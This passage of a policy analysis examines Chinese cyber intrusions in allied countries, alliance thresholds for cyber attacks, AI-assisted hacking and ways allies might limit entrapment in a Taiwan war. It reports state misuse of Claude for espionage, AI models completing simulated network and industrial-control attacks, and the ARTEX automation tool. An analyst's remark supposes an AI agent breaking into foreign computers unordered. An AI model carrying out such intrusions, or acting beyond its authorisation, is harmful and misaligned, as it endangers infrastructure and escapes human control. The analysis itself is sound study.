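Most of the publicly confirmed Chinese intrusions in allied countries look like espionage. American officials distinguish Volt Typhoon from Salt Typhoon, a group that spies on telecoms networks. In August 2025, American agencies and foreign partners said that Chinese hackers had long-term access to networks around the world, which fed what CISA (2025) called "global espionage systems".

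| Place | What officials reported | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 | Police linked about 210 attacks since 2019 to a group they suspect is Chinese | Espionage |
| Canada, 2025 | Hackers, almost certainly from Salt Typhoon, broke into a telecoms company's equipment | Espionage |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Salt Typhoon reached the routers of small internet providers | Espionage |
| Australia, 2025 | Chinese groups probed telecoms and other critical infrastructure | Espionage, and feared sabotage |
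| Singapore, 2026 | A group that researchers link to China entered all four main telecoms companies | Unclear; no disruption |
| European Commission, 2026 | An AI-generated attack led officials to take several applications offline | Unknown; no official attribution |

The Australian case comes closest to preparation for disruption. Mike Burgess, who heads the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, said that Volt Typhoon had entered American networks "to pre-position for sabotage" and that Chinese hackers had also been probing Australia's infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). He did not publicly confirm that any had got in. Government criminologists estimated that one act of cyber sabotage against Australian infrastructure would cost A$1.1 billion (University of Queensland, 2025).

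The European Commission confirmed in November 2026 that it had been attacked but refused to say who was responsible, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Days later, Euronews reported that China-backed hackers were suspected, in *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026). That report does not establish who was responsible, and the motive remains unknown.

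There is much less public evidence of hidden Chinese access to ports and power grids in allied countries than in the United States. China may have concentrated on the country whose forces matter most, or allied governments may have found less or kept their findings secret. Allied governments do take the threat seriously. In April 2026, agencies from Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden joined the five English-speaking intelligence partners in warning about the networks of hijacked devices that Chinese groups use to hide. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that one of those groups, Flax Typhoon, mainly targets Taiwanese networks and American military systems connected with Taiwan.

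### Why the purpose of access is hard to judge

A hacker who can read a port's schedules can often stop its cranes with the same password. The intrusion looks the same whether the hacker is later ordered to spy or to cause damage. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that American officials told NPR that Volt Typhoon's targets are useful for both gathering intelligence and causing physical damage. American agencies inferred that the purpose was sabotage because a small water utility has few secrets worth five years of maintaining access. That reasoning is weaker for telecoms companies, whose networks are valuable to both spies and saboteurs.

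Access can also serve as a deterrent, but only if the other side knows about it, and a government that knows about it can remove it. This may explain why the Chinese officials in Geneva hinted without giving details. The United States has apparently used the same method. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American officials had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

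Removing an intruder from a network can raise tension. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, called a related problem the cybersecurity dilemma, in which states break into one another's networks for defensive reasons and the victims can't tell this from preparation for attack. In a Taiwan crisis, Japan would have good reason to hunt for hackers and to tell power companies to cut their outside connections. Gertz's *Feds urge greater protection of critical infrastructure from Chinese hacks(Ⅲ)* reports that a CISA programme already gives American operators similar advice, to be ready to run without reliable telecoms, internet or outside suppliers. If dozens of Japanese companies disconnected in one week, Beijing might conclude that Japan was about to enter the war and that Chinese hackers had only days left to use their access.

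Governments could also mistake an accident or a crime for an enemy attack. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to American flights and failures at large banks came within a few days of an FBI warning about a new AI hacking tool. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that nobody has found evidence connecting these events. In July 2023 criminals used ransomware that stopped container handling at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, for more than two days. During a blockade of Taiwan, a Japanese cabinet might have to judge within hours whether such a stoppage was China's first move.

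### When a cyber attack counts as an armed attack

America's allies have mostly agreed that a cyber attack could trigger their treaties, and have avoided saying which attacks would.

| Alliance | What the governments have said about cyber attacks |
|---|---|
| NATO | Could lead to Article 5, case by case (2014); several smaller attacks together might also qualify (2021) |
| United States and Japan | Could be an armed attack under Article V, case by case and after close consultation (2019) |
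| United States and Australia | Would consult and decide on options if an attack threatened either country's security (2011) |
| United States and South Korea | Agreed to discuss how the treaty applies in cyberspace (2023) |
| United States and the Philippines | Defence guidelines list cyberspace among the areas where threats may arise (2023) |

The vagueness lets governments avoid a war over a minor incident, and it keeps an attacker from working just below a published limit. It also makes classifying an attack a political choice. This matters especially in Japan, which has a right to be consulted about American combat operations from its bases unless they respond to an attack on Japan. If the two governments declared that a blackout in Okinawa was such an attack, Japan would lose its main means of keeping American aircraft out of the fighting. Washington would therefore have a reason to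 call the blackout an attack, and a hesitant Japanese cabinet would have a reason to resist. But Tokyo would want to call it an attack if it feared that the Americans would leave it to deal with the damage alone.

NATO's collective defence clause, Article 5, covers members' territory in Europe and North America, so it would apply to a Californian port but not to Hawaii or Guam. China could therefore disrupt American reinforcements at Guam without raising the question of Article 5, while an attack on the American mainland could require 31 other governments to consider it. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* reports that Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital matters, repeated in December 2026 that a large cyber attack could in some circumstances justify invoking the clause. That month's NATO exercise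 was the first in its series to use attacks on real European government systems and companies. In the scenario, the attackers cut power and blocked railways to stop troops from moving, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. The attackers used Russian methods, but blocked railways would hinder troops heading for a port regardless of who the attacker was.

Japan went beyond declarations in May 2025, when its parliament passed an "active cyber defence" law. The law comes into force in stages, with full operation due in 2027. It lets the government collect technical data, such as network addresses, from communications that pass through Japan to or from other countries. Operators of essential infrastructure must report intrusions. If the government expects serious harm, police can enter and disable a server that attackers are using. The prime minister can order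 the armed forces to do the same against an especially sophisticated foreign attack. An independent commission normally has to approve these operations in advance.

Japanese law classifies disabling an attacker's server as policing, so Japan can do it in peacetime without declaring a survival-threatening situation. This gives the cabinet an option short of war, which lowers one risk of escalation. But the server may be in a third country, since Chinese groups route their activity through other people's machines, and Beijing need not accept the Japanese classification. If Japan disabled servers during a Taiwan crisis to protect a port that American ships were using, Chinese commanders could reasonably see it as help for the American war effort.

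### What AI adds

AI has begun to do work that previously limited how many networks a state could break into at once. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each operation. The model made mistakes, and its output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. The campaign was espionage, but preparing to disrupt a network also starts with breaking into it.

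Government tests in 2026 showed rapid improvement in AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In April the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. In May the institute reported that a newer version had also completed, in some attempts, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, the kind of system an attacker would need to reach to cut off power. The simulations had no defenders trying to stop the model, so they are better evidence of what AI could do to a poorly protected utility than to a well-guarded one. Small utilities near military bases are often poorly protected.

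Weaker attackers can now use similar tools. The FBI warned in November 2026 that intruders using ARTEX, a freely available program that connects to many AI models, had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Accounts of its use by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ widely. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the group compromised at least nine of more than 200 targeted organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 140 breached in 11 days. South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had mostly used ARTEX to attack more than 90 organisations. Governments have more trouble identifying an attacker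 in a crisis when criminals and intelligence services use the same program.

If AI speeds up hacking, it could raise or lower the risk of escalation. If hackers can regain access within hours, Chinese commanders lose less when Japan removes them, and have less reason to act before Japan starts searching for them. But a state that no longer needs five years to prepare also gives less warning, and could extend a crisis to a dozen allies in the time it now takes to attack one or two. AI helps defenders too, and NATO announced in 2026 that it would use OpenAI's models to find weaknesses in its software. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, but a water utility may run the same control equipment for decades.

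### Whether disruption would keep allies out or bring them in

China might hope that blackouts would persuade an ally's voters that Taiwan was not worth the trouble, but an attack on civilians could instead make those voters see the conflict as their own. Public opinion research partly supports both views, depending on whether anyone dies. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyber attack than against a conventional attack that did the same damage. In experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel, Ryan Shandler and colleagues found that cyber attacks that killed people raised support for military retaliation about as much as conventional ones did, while cyber attacks that killed no one raised it much less. However, survey respondents know that the attack is imaginary, and none of these studies covered Japan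 or Australia.

Governments have also responded to cyberattacks with restraint. In July 2022, Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services, apparently because Albania shelters an Iranian opposition group. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but only broke off diplomatic relations, and it continued to shelter the group. In February 2022, as its invasion of Ukraine began, Russia disabled a satellite internet service and cut remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Germany neither treated this as an armed attack nor abandoned Ukraine. In July 2026, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) condemned Russia's cyber activity as a threat to allied security, but NATO went no further.

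So far, limited disruption has done little to frighten governments into changing policy or to bring them into a war. But none of the recorded cases involved a long midwinter blackout or stopped American forces from leaving an ally's port. A power cut at a hospital would probably produce a stronger reaction than a website going down.

China's calculation would also depend on what it expected the ally to do anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally's help is worth 10 to the United States if the ally joins the war, and that cyber disruption would cut this to 7.

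| Chance that the ally joins if China leaves it alone | Expected help to the United States | Chance of joining above which the attack backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Never backfires |
| 50% | 5 | 71% |
| 20% | 2 | 29% |

A cyberattack on an ally that is 90% likely to fight helps Beijing even if it makes the ally certain to join, because the ally's expected contribution falls from 9 to 7. Attacking an ally with only a 20% chance of joining backfires if it raises that chance above 29%. Japan's firmer statements since November 2025 may therefore have made its ports and power grid, as well as its bases, more likely early targets. Australia and the European members of the coalition have more protection while Beijing still thinks they might stay out.

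## Ways to limit entrapment, and what they cost

An ally that Beijing expects to fight in a Taiwan war is likely to be an early target, but if it promises to stay out, the war becomes easier for China to win. Governments looking for a way around this choice can attach conditions to their promises, keep a veto over bases and data, or separate chip policy from defence. They can also reassure Beijing and open channels for communicating in a crisis. Each of these measures weakens deterrence or reduces an ally's trust.

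### Ambiguity, clarity and a pledge that lapses

American officials use strategic ambiguity to restrain both Beijing, which cannot rule out that the United States will fight for Taiwan, and Taipei, which cannot count on it.

A clear pledge might remove the second restraint. In April 2001 President George W. Bush said the United States would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. In August 2002 President Chen Shui-bian said there was one country on each side of the strait, and by late 2003 Bush was publicly rebuking him. But Chen had his own voters to please, and American officials had quickly played down Bush's remark, so the episode is only weak evidence that the pledge emboldened him.

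Matthew Turpin, a former White House official, still wants the United States to commit clearly to defending Taiwan. His paper is one of five in a 2026 series from the Brookings Institution and RAND, which Ryan Hass, Jude Blanchette and colleagues introduce in *Cross-Strait crossroads*. Turpin argues that ambiguity was part of a compromise meant to hold China to peaceful methods, and that China has broken the compromise with its military build-up. He thinks Beijing is now more likely to miscalculate if it has to guess what the United States would do. Hass and Blanchette, who edited the series, think that supporters of clarity and of ambiguity mostly disagree about how Beijing reads American signals, and that nobody has the evidence to settle it. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that he would defend Taiwan, and each time his aides said that policy had not changed. China had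 not attacked before these statements and did not attack after them, so they don't show which policy deters better.

A third option is a clear pledge that lapses if Taipei provokes the war. The 1954 notes similarly forbade a specific act, the use of force without American agreement. A modern version would need to name acts that are as easy to observe. One possible list comes from Chen's 2000 inaugural speech, in which he promised not to declare independence, change the country's official name, write a two-state formula into the constitution or hold a referendum on independence, as long as Beijing did not intend to use force.

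Such a clause gives Beijing the same opening as Rubin's exception for entrapment. Suppose China thinks there is a 90% chance that the United States would honour a pledge it regarded as binding, but a 40% chance that Washington would accept that Taipei had broken the condition. China would then put the chance of American intervention at 54%, roughly what ambiguity offers. Defining the condition as a short list of formal acts would keep the second probability low. A vague word such as "provocation" would raise it and leave Taipei unsure what it was allowed to do.

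### Whether to fight for Taiwan at all

The five Brookings and RAND authors all want to change American policy, but only one wants the United States to give up the option of fighting. The drawbacks below are those most relevant to Snyder's dilemma.

| Author | Recommendation | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kharis Templeman | Oppose unilateral changes by either side; tell Beijing that Washington will not oppose peaceful unification | Taipei may suspect a deal |
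| Bonnie Glaser | Organise a coalition to discourage the use of force; encourage talks across the strait | More countries face Chinese retaliation |
| David Sacks | Answer each increase in Chinese pressure short of war with more help for Taiwan and its neighbours | Each round brings more forces close together |
| Matthew Turpin | Make the commitment clear | Taipei may take more risks |
| Jennifer Kavanagh | Rule out fighting for Taiwan | Taiwan may arm recklessly or give in; China may see an opening |

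In *A strategy for staying out*, Kavanagh argues that the United States could live with the loss of Taiwan but might not come through a war to prevent it unharmed. Even if the United States won, she expects tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths on each side and a risk of nuclear escalation. She points out that, according to the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, American forces cannot deter China along the island chain from Japan to the Philippines without allied help. She adds that nobody knows how much help the allies would give.

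Kavanagh also proposes moving most U.S. forces off Okinawa and some away from Luzon, and bringing home about 500 military trainers from Taiwan, because a Chinese strike on any of them could pull the United States into the war. Washington would keep selling arms to Taiwan but give it responsibility for its own defence by 2030. During a war, Kavanagh would allow some intelligence and logistics support, as far as the United States could give it without joining in. That leaves very little room, since sending the location of a Chinese ship for a strike could make the United States a party to the war.

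The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has made much the same case. The title of a 2025 article by its China specialist, Michael Swaine, calls Taiwan a "non-vital" American interest, meaning one not worth a war with a nuclear power. Kavanagh cites Swaine among the writers who doubt that holding Taiwan would transform China's military position. Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2022 that China could base submarines and sensors on the island to threaten American ships far out in the Pacific. Kavanagh replies that the gain would be marginal, because better submarines and satellites will soon give China much of it anyway.

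Templeman disagrees about how much the United States has at stake in Taiwan. Besides the island's geography and its place in the world economy, he counts its democracy and its role as a test of American commitments elsewhere. The dispute over those commitments is partly about where the retreat would stop. Critics in the workshops asked why the case for leaving Taiwan would not apply to the rest of the island chain, which is also hard to defend against a nuclear-armed neighbour. Kavanagh answers that Washington would help Japan and the Philippines to arm and would keep forces in northern Japan, Guam and Australia. That does set a limit, though Tokyo might wonder how committed Washington would be to defending Okinawa after withdrawing its forces from there.

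The two sides also disagree about how Taiwan would react to losing an implicit American guarantee. Kavanagh expects the loss to make Taiwan face its situation. Hass and Blanchette cite polls in which Taiwanese support for higher defence spending and armed resistance depends on believing that the United States would come to help. If those polls are a good guide, withdrawing the guarantee would weaken Taiwan's defences, which would make Washington even less willing to help. Kavanagh accepts that Taiwan might choose an accommodation with Beijing instead, and says the United States should let it.

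Kavanagh's plan is most dangerous during the transition, as she partly concedes. If American forces leave quickly and Taiwan needs until 2030 to build up its missiles and drones, China's best chance to attack falls in between, and Washington would have created that closing window. Kavanagh thinks Beijing would stay patient as long as unification still looked possible, since an invasion would be hard even against Taiwan alone. But supporters of a firmer policy have not fully addressed nuclear escalation, the risk on which the case for staying out mainly depends. Hass and Blanchette admit that the workshops treated it as a background assumption, and that the papers do not fully account for how China's growing arsenal affects American promises.

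### Consultation, vetoes and disconnection

An ally can limit entrapment without changing the American pledge by keeping a say over what happens on its territory. Japan, for example, has a right to prior consultation. Britain has a similar understanding with the United States, dating from 1952, that the two countries will decide jointly on the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency.

An ally can limit entrapment by vetoing the use of its territory. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve a plan for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the Americans invaded from Kuwait instead. Turkey lost an aid package worth billions of dollars but kept its place in NATO. The consequences were worse for New Zealand, which in 1985 turned away an American destroyer that might have carried nuclear weapons. The following year Washington suspended its obligations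 to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty. The outcomes probably differed more because of how much Washington needed each country than because of what each refused, so a small ally may risk more by refusing.

Both refusals concerned ships or soldiers, which a government can see arriving, so shared data needs a different kind of veto. The best precedent is Germany's conduct in 2011, when it withdrew its crew members from NATO's jointly manned radar aircraft over the Mediterranean to keep them out of the war in Libya. Other members replaced them. NATO had days to adjust, and Libya posed little threat to the aircraft.

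An ally in a fused targeting network would have to settle in peacetime how it could limit its involvement. It could send missile warnings and targeting data through separate feeds, place its own officer in the operations centre with authority to block the targeting data, and practise cutting it off. It could also choose whether, by default, data flows to American weapons until the cabinet stops it, or stops when fighting begins and resumes only if the cabinet agrees. The second default gives the ally a much better claim that it has not joined the war.

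A disconnection right could deprive the coalition of an ally's data in the first hours of fighting, when it matters most. American planners who could not count on Japanese radars would build their own or station more radars on Guam, which would give them less reason to protect Japan. The right is therefore more useful to Australia or a European ally, which Beijing might prefer to leave alone, than to a country like Japan, whose islands would lie beside the fighting.

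### Keeping chip controls apart from defence

A government that enforces chip controls can try to make clear that it is not promising to fight. Cold War Europe offers a good precedent. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee that operated from 1950 to 1994. Neutral Switzerland agreed in 1951 to limit its own strategic exports, and neutral Sweden also co-operated. Neither promised to defend anyone, and Moscow continued to accept both as neutral.

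Washington and Beijing already keep AI talks and chip exports partly separate when it suits them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, suggested in May 2026 that leaving chip exports to other meetings would improve the atmosphere of AI talks. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres took effect the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but chips appeared neither in Trump's opening remarks nor in the Chinese account of the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. There is little separation within the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department helped write the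 chip rule.

Allies would lose some leverage by completely separating technology controls from defence commitments. The threat to stop servicing chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan links the two and is probably useful. The Netherlands could keep that threat and still justify its peacetime controls on other grounds, such as the military use of the chips. It would then be committed to imposing sanctions but not to fighting. Beijing may ignore the distinction, since its Taiwan Affairs Office treats chips and Taiwan as one problem. Kavanagh would have Washington blur it too, by offering China access to American technology in return for a peaceful approach to unification. If Washington made that trade, it would be using controls whose cost its allies had helped bear to secure a bargain over Taiwan.

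### Reassuring Beijing

A threat deters only if the other side expects to be spared if it complies. On Taiwan, much of that reassurance depends on how the United States words its position on independence. It says it "does not support" independence, and Beijing wants it to say it "opposes" independence. Trump said "does not support" in Shenzhen, according to a Chinese account reported by Outlook India. Kavanagh would offer "opposes" in exchange for serious talks between Beijing and Taipei. Templeman would go only as far as promising not to oppose peaceful unification.

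Earlier American reassurances to Beijing have had side effects in Taipei. In June 1998 President Clinton said in Shanghai that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership of organisations that require statehood. A year later President Lee Teng-hui described relations across the strait as "special state-to-state relations". Many observers thought he did so partly to stop Taiwan's position from eroding further. Beijing broke off talks in response. The Reagan administration handled the same problem more carefully in 1982. It told Beijing in a joint communiqué that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, and privately assured Taipei that it had set no date for ending them. Both governments got something, though the two promises were hard to reconcile.

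Beijing may also accept one reassurance and then ask for another. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judges that China wants to head off new export controls while encouraging Washington to "manage" Taiwan's behaviour. Both governments praised "strategic stability" after the May summit, but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) found that they meant different things by it.

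Reassuring China about chips would mean telling it how far denial will go. In November Trump suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, HeadTopics reports. A published rule with a fixed lag would work much like the expiry dates that Pham and Scholten suggest for the controls, though it would add to China's computing power. Trump undercut the idea within days by saying he would accept no chip sales to China at all, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Beijing has little reason to rely on a limit that Trump can change in an interview.

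### The AI-incident channel

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held a first session before the September summit in Washington. At that summit, the two governments agreed to meet again by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country without anyone ordering it to. He notes that each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists the same gaps: which incidents count, how fast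 to report them, what to share, and what happens if one side says nothing.

By mid-November the US and Chinese governments had added statements but few procedures. Bessent said on 10 November that they were establishing the channel and expected to compare methods of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the Shenzhen talks, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In China's published account, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

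Even if both sides kept the pledge on military AI, it would not cover the accidents most likely to entrap an ally. The pledge covers major operations, so it would not apply if a Japanese destroyer fired one interceptor in automatic mode. A stricter version that covered such shots would slow defences that have only minutes to work. The channel between Washington and Beijing has a similar gap, because the radar, port or launcher involved may belong to Japan or the Philippines.

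Crisis channels have worked when both sides wanted to use them. In June 1967 Washington used its hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israel had attacked, and were not joining the Arab–Israeli war. Channels have been less reliable in disputes over Taiwan. China cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. Of these remedies, a crisis channel weakens deterrence the least, but an ally may still worry about what the two powers settle without it.

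### Allies that arm and hedge

Each way of reducing entrapment gives some ally a new reason to fear abandonment. That fear led Taiwan to work secretly towards a nuclear weapon from the 1960s, and the United States forced it to stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. Kavanagh names a renewed attempt as one of the main risks of her plan, because it would almost guarantee a Chinese strike. In recent polls, about 70% or more of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

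Allies could hedge more quietly through their choice of technology suppliers. KJZZ reports that on 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it, Pax Silica members such as the United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centres with American firms, would have good reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

Kavanagh thinks it would be good if China's neighbours armed heavily, since this would lighten the American burden. It might also deter China better than a distant protector whose commitment is in doubt. But Jin Canrong argues that Beijing has less time to resolve the Taiwan question because Japan may fully rearm, and an American withdrawal would bring that closer.
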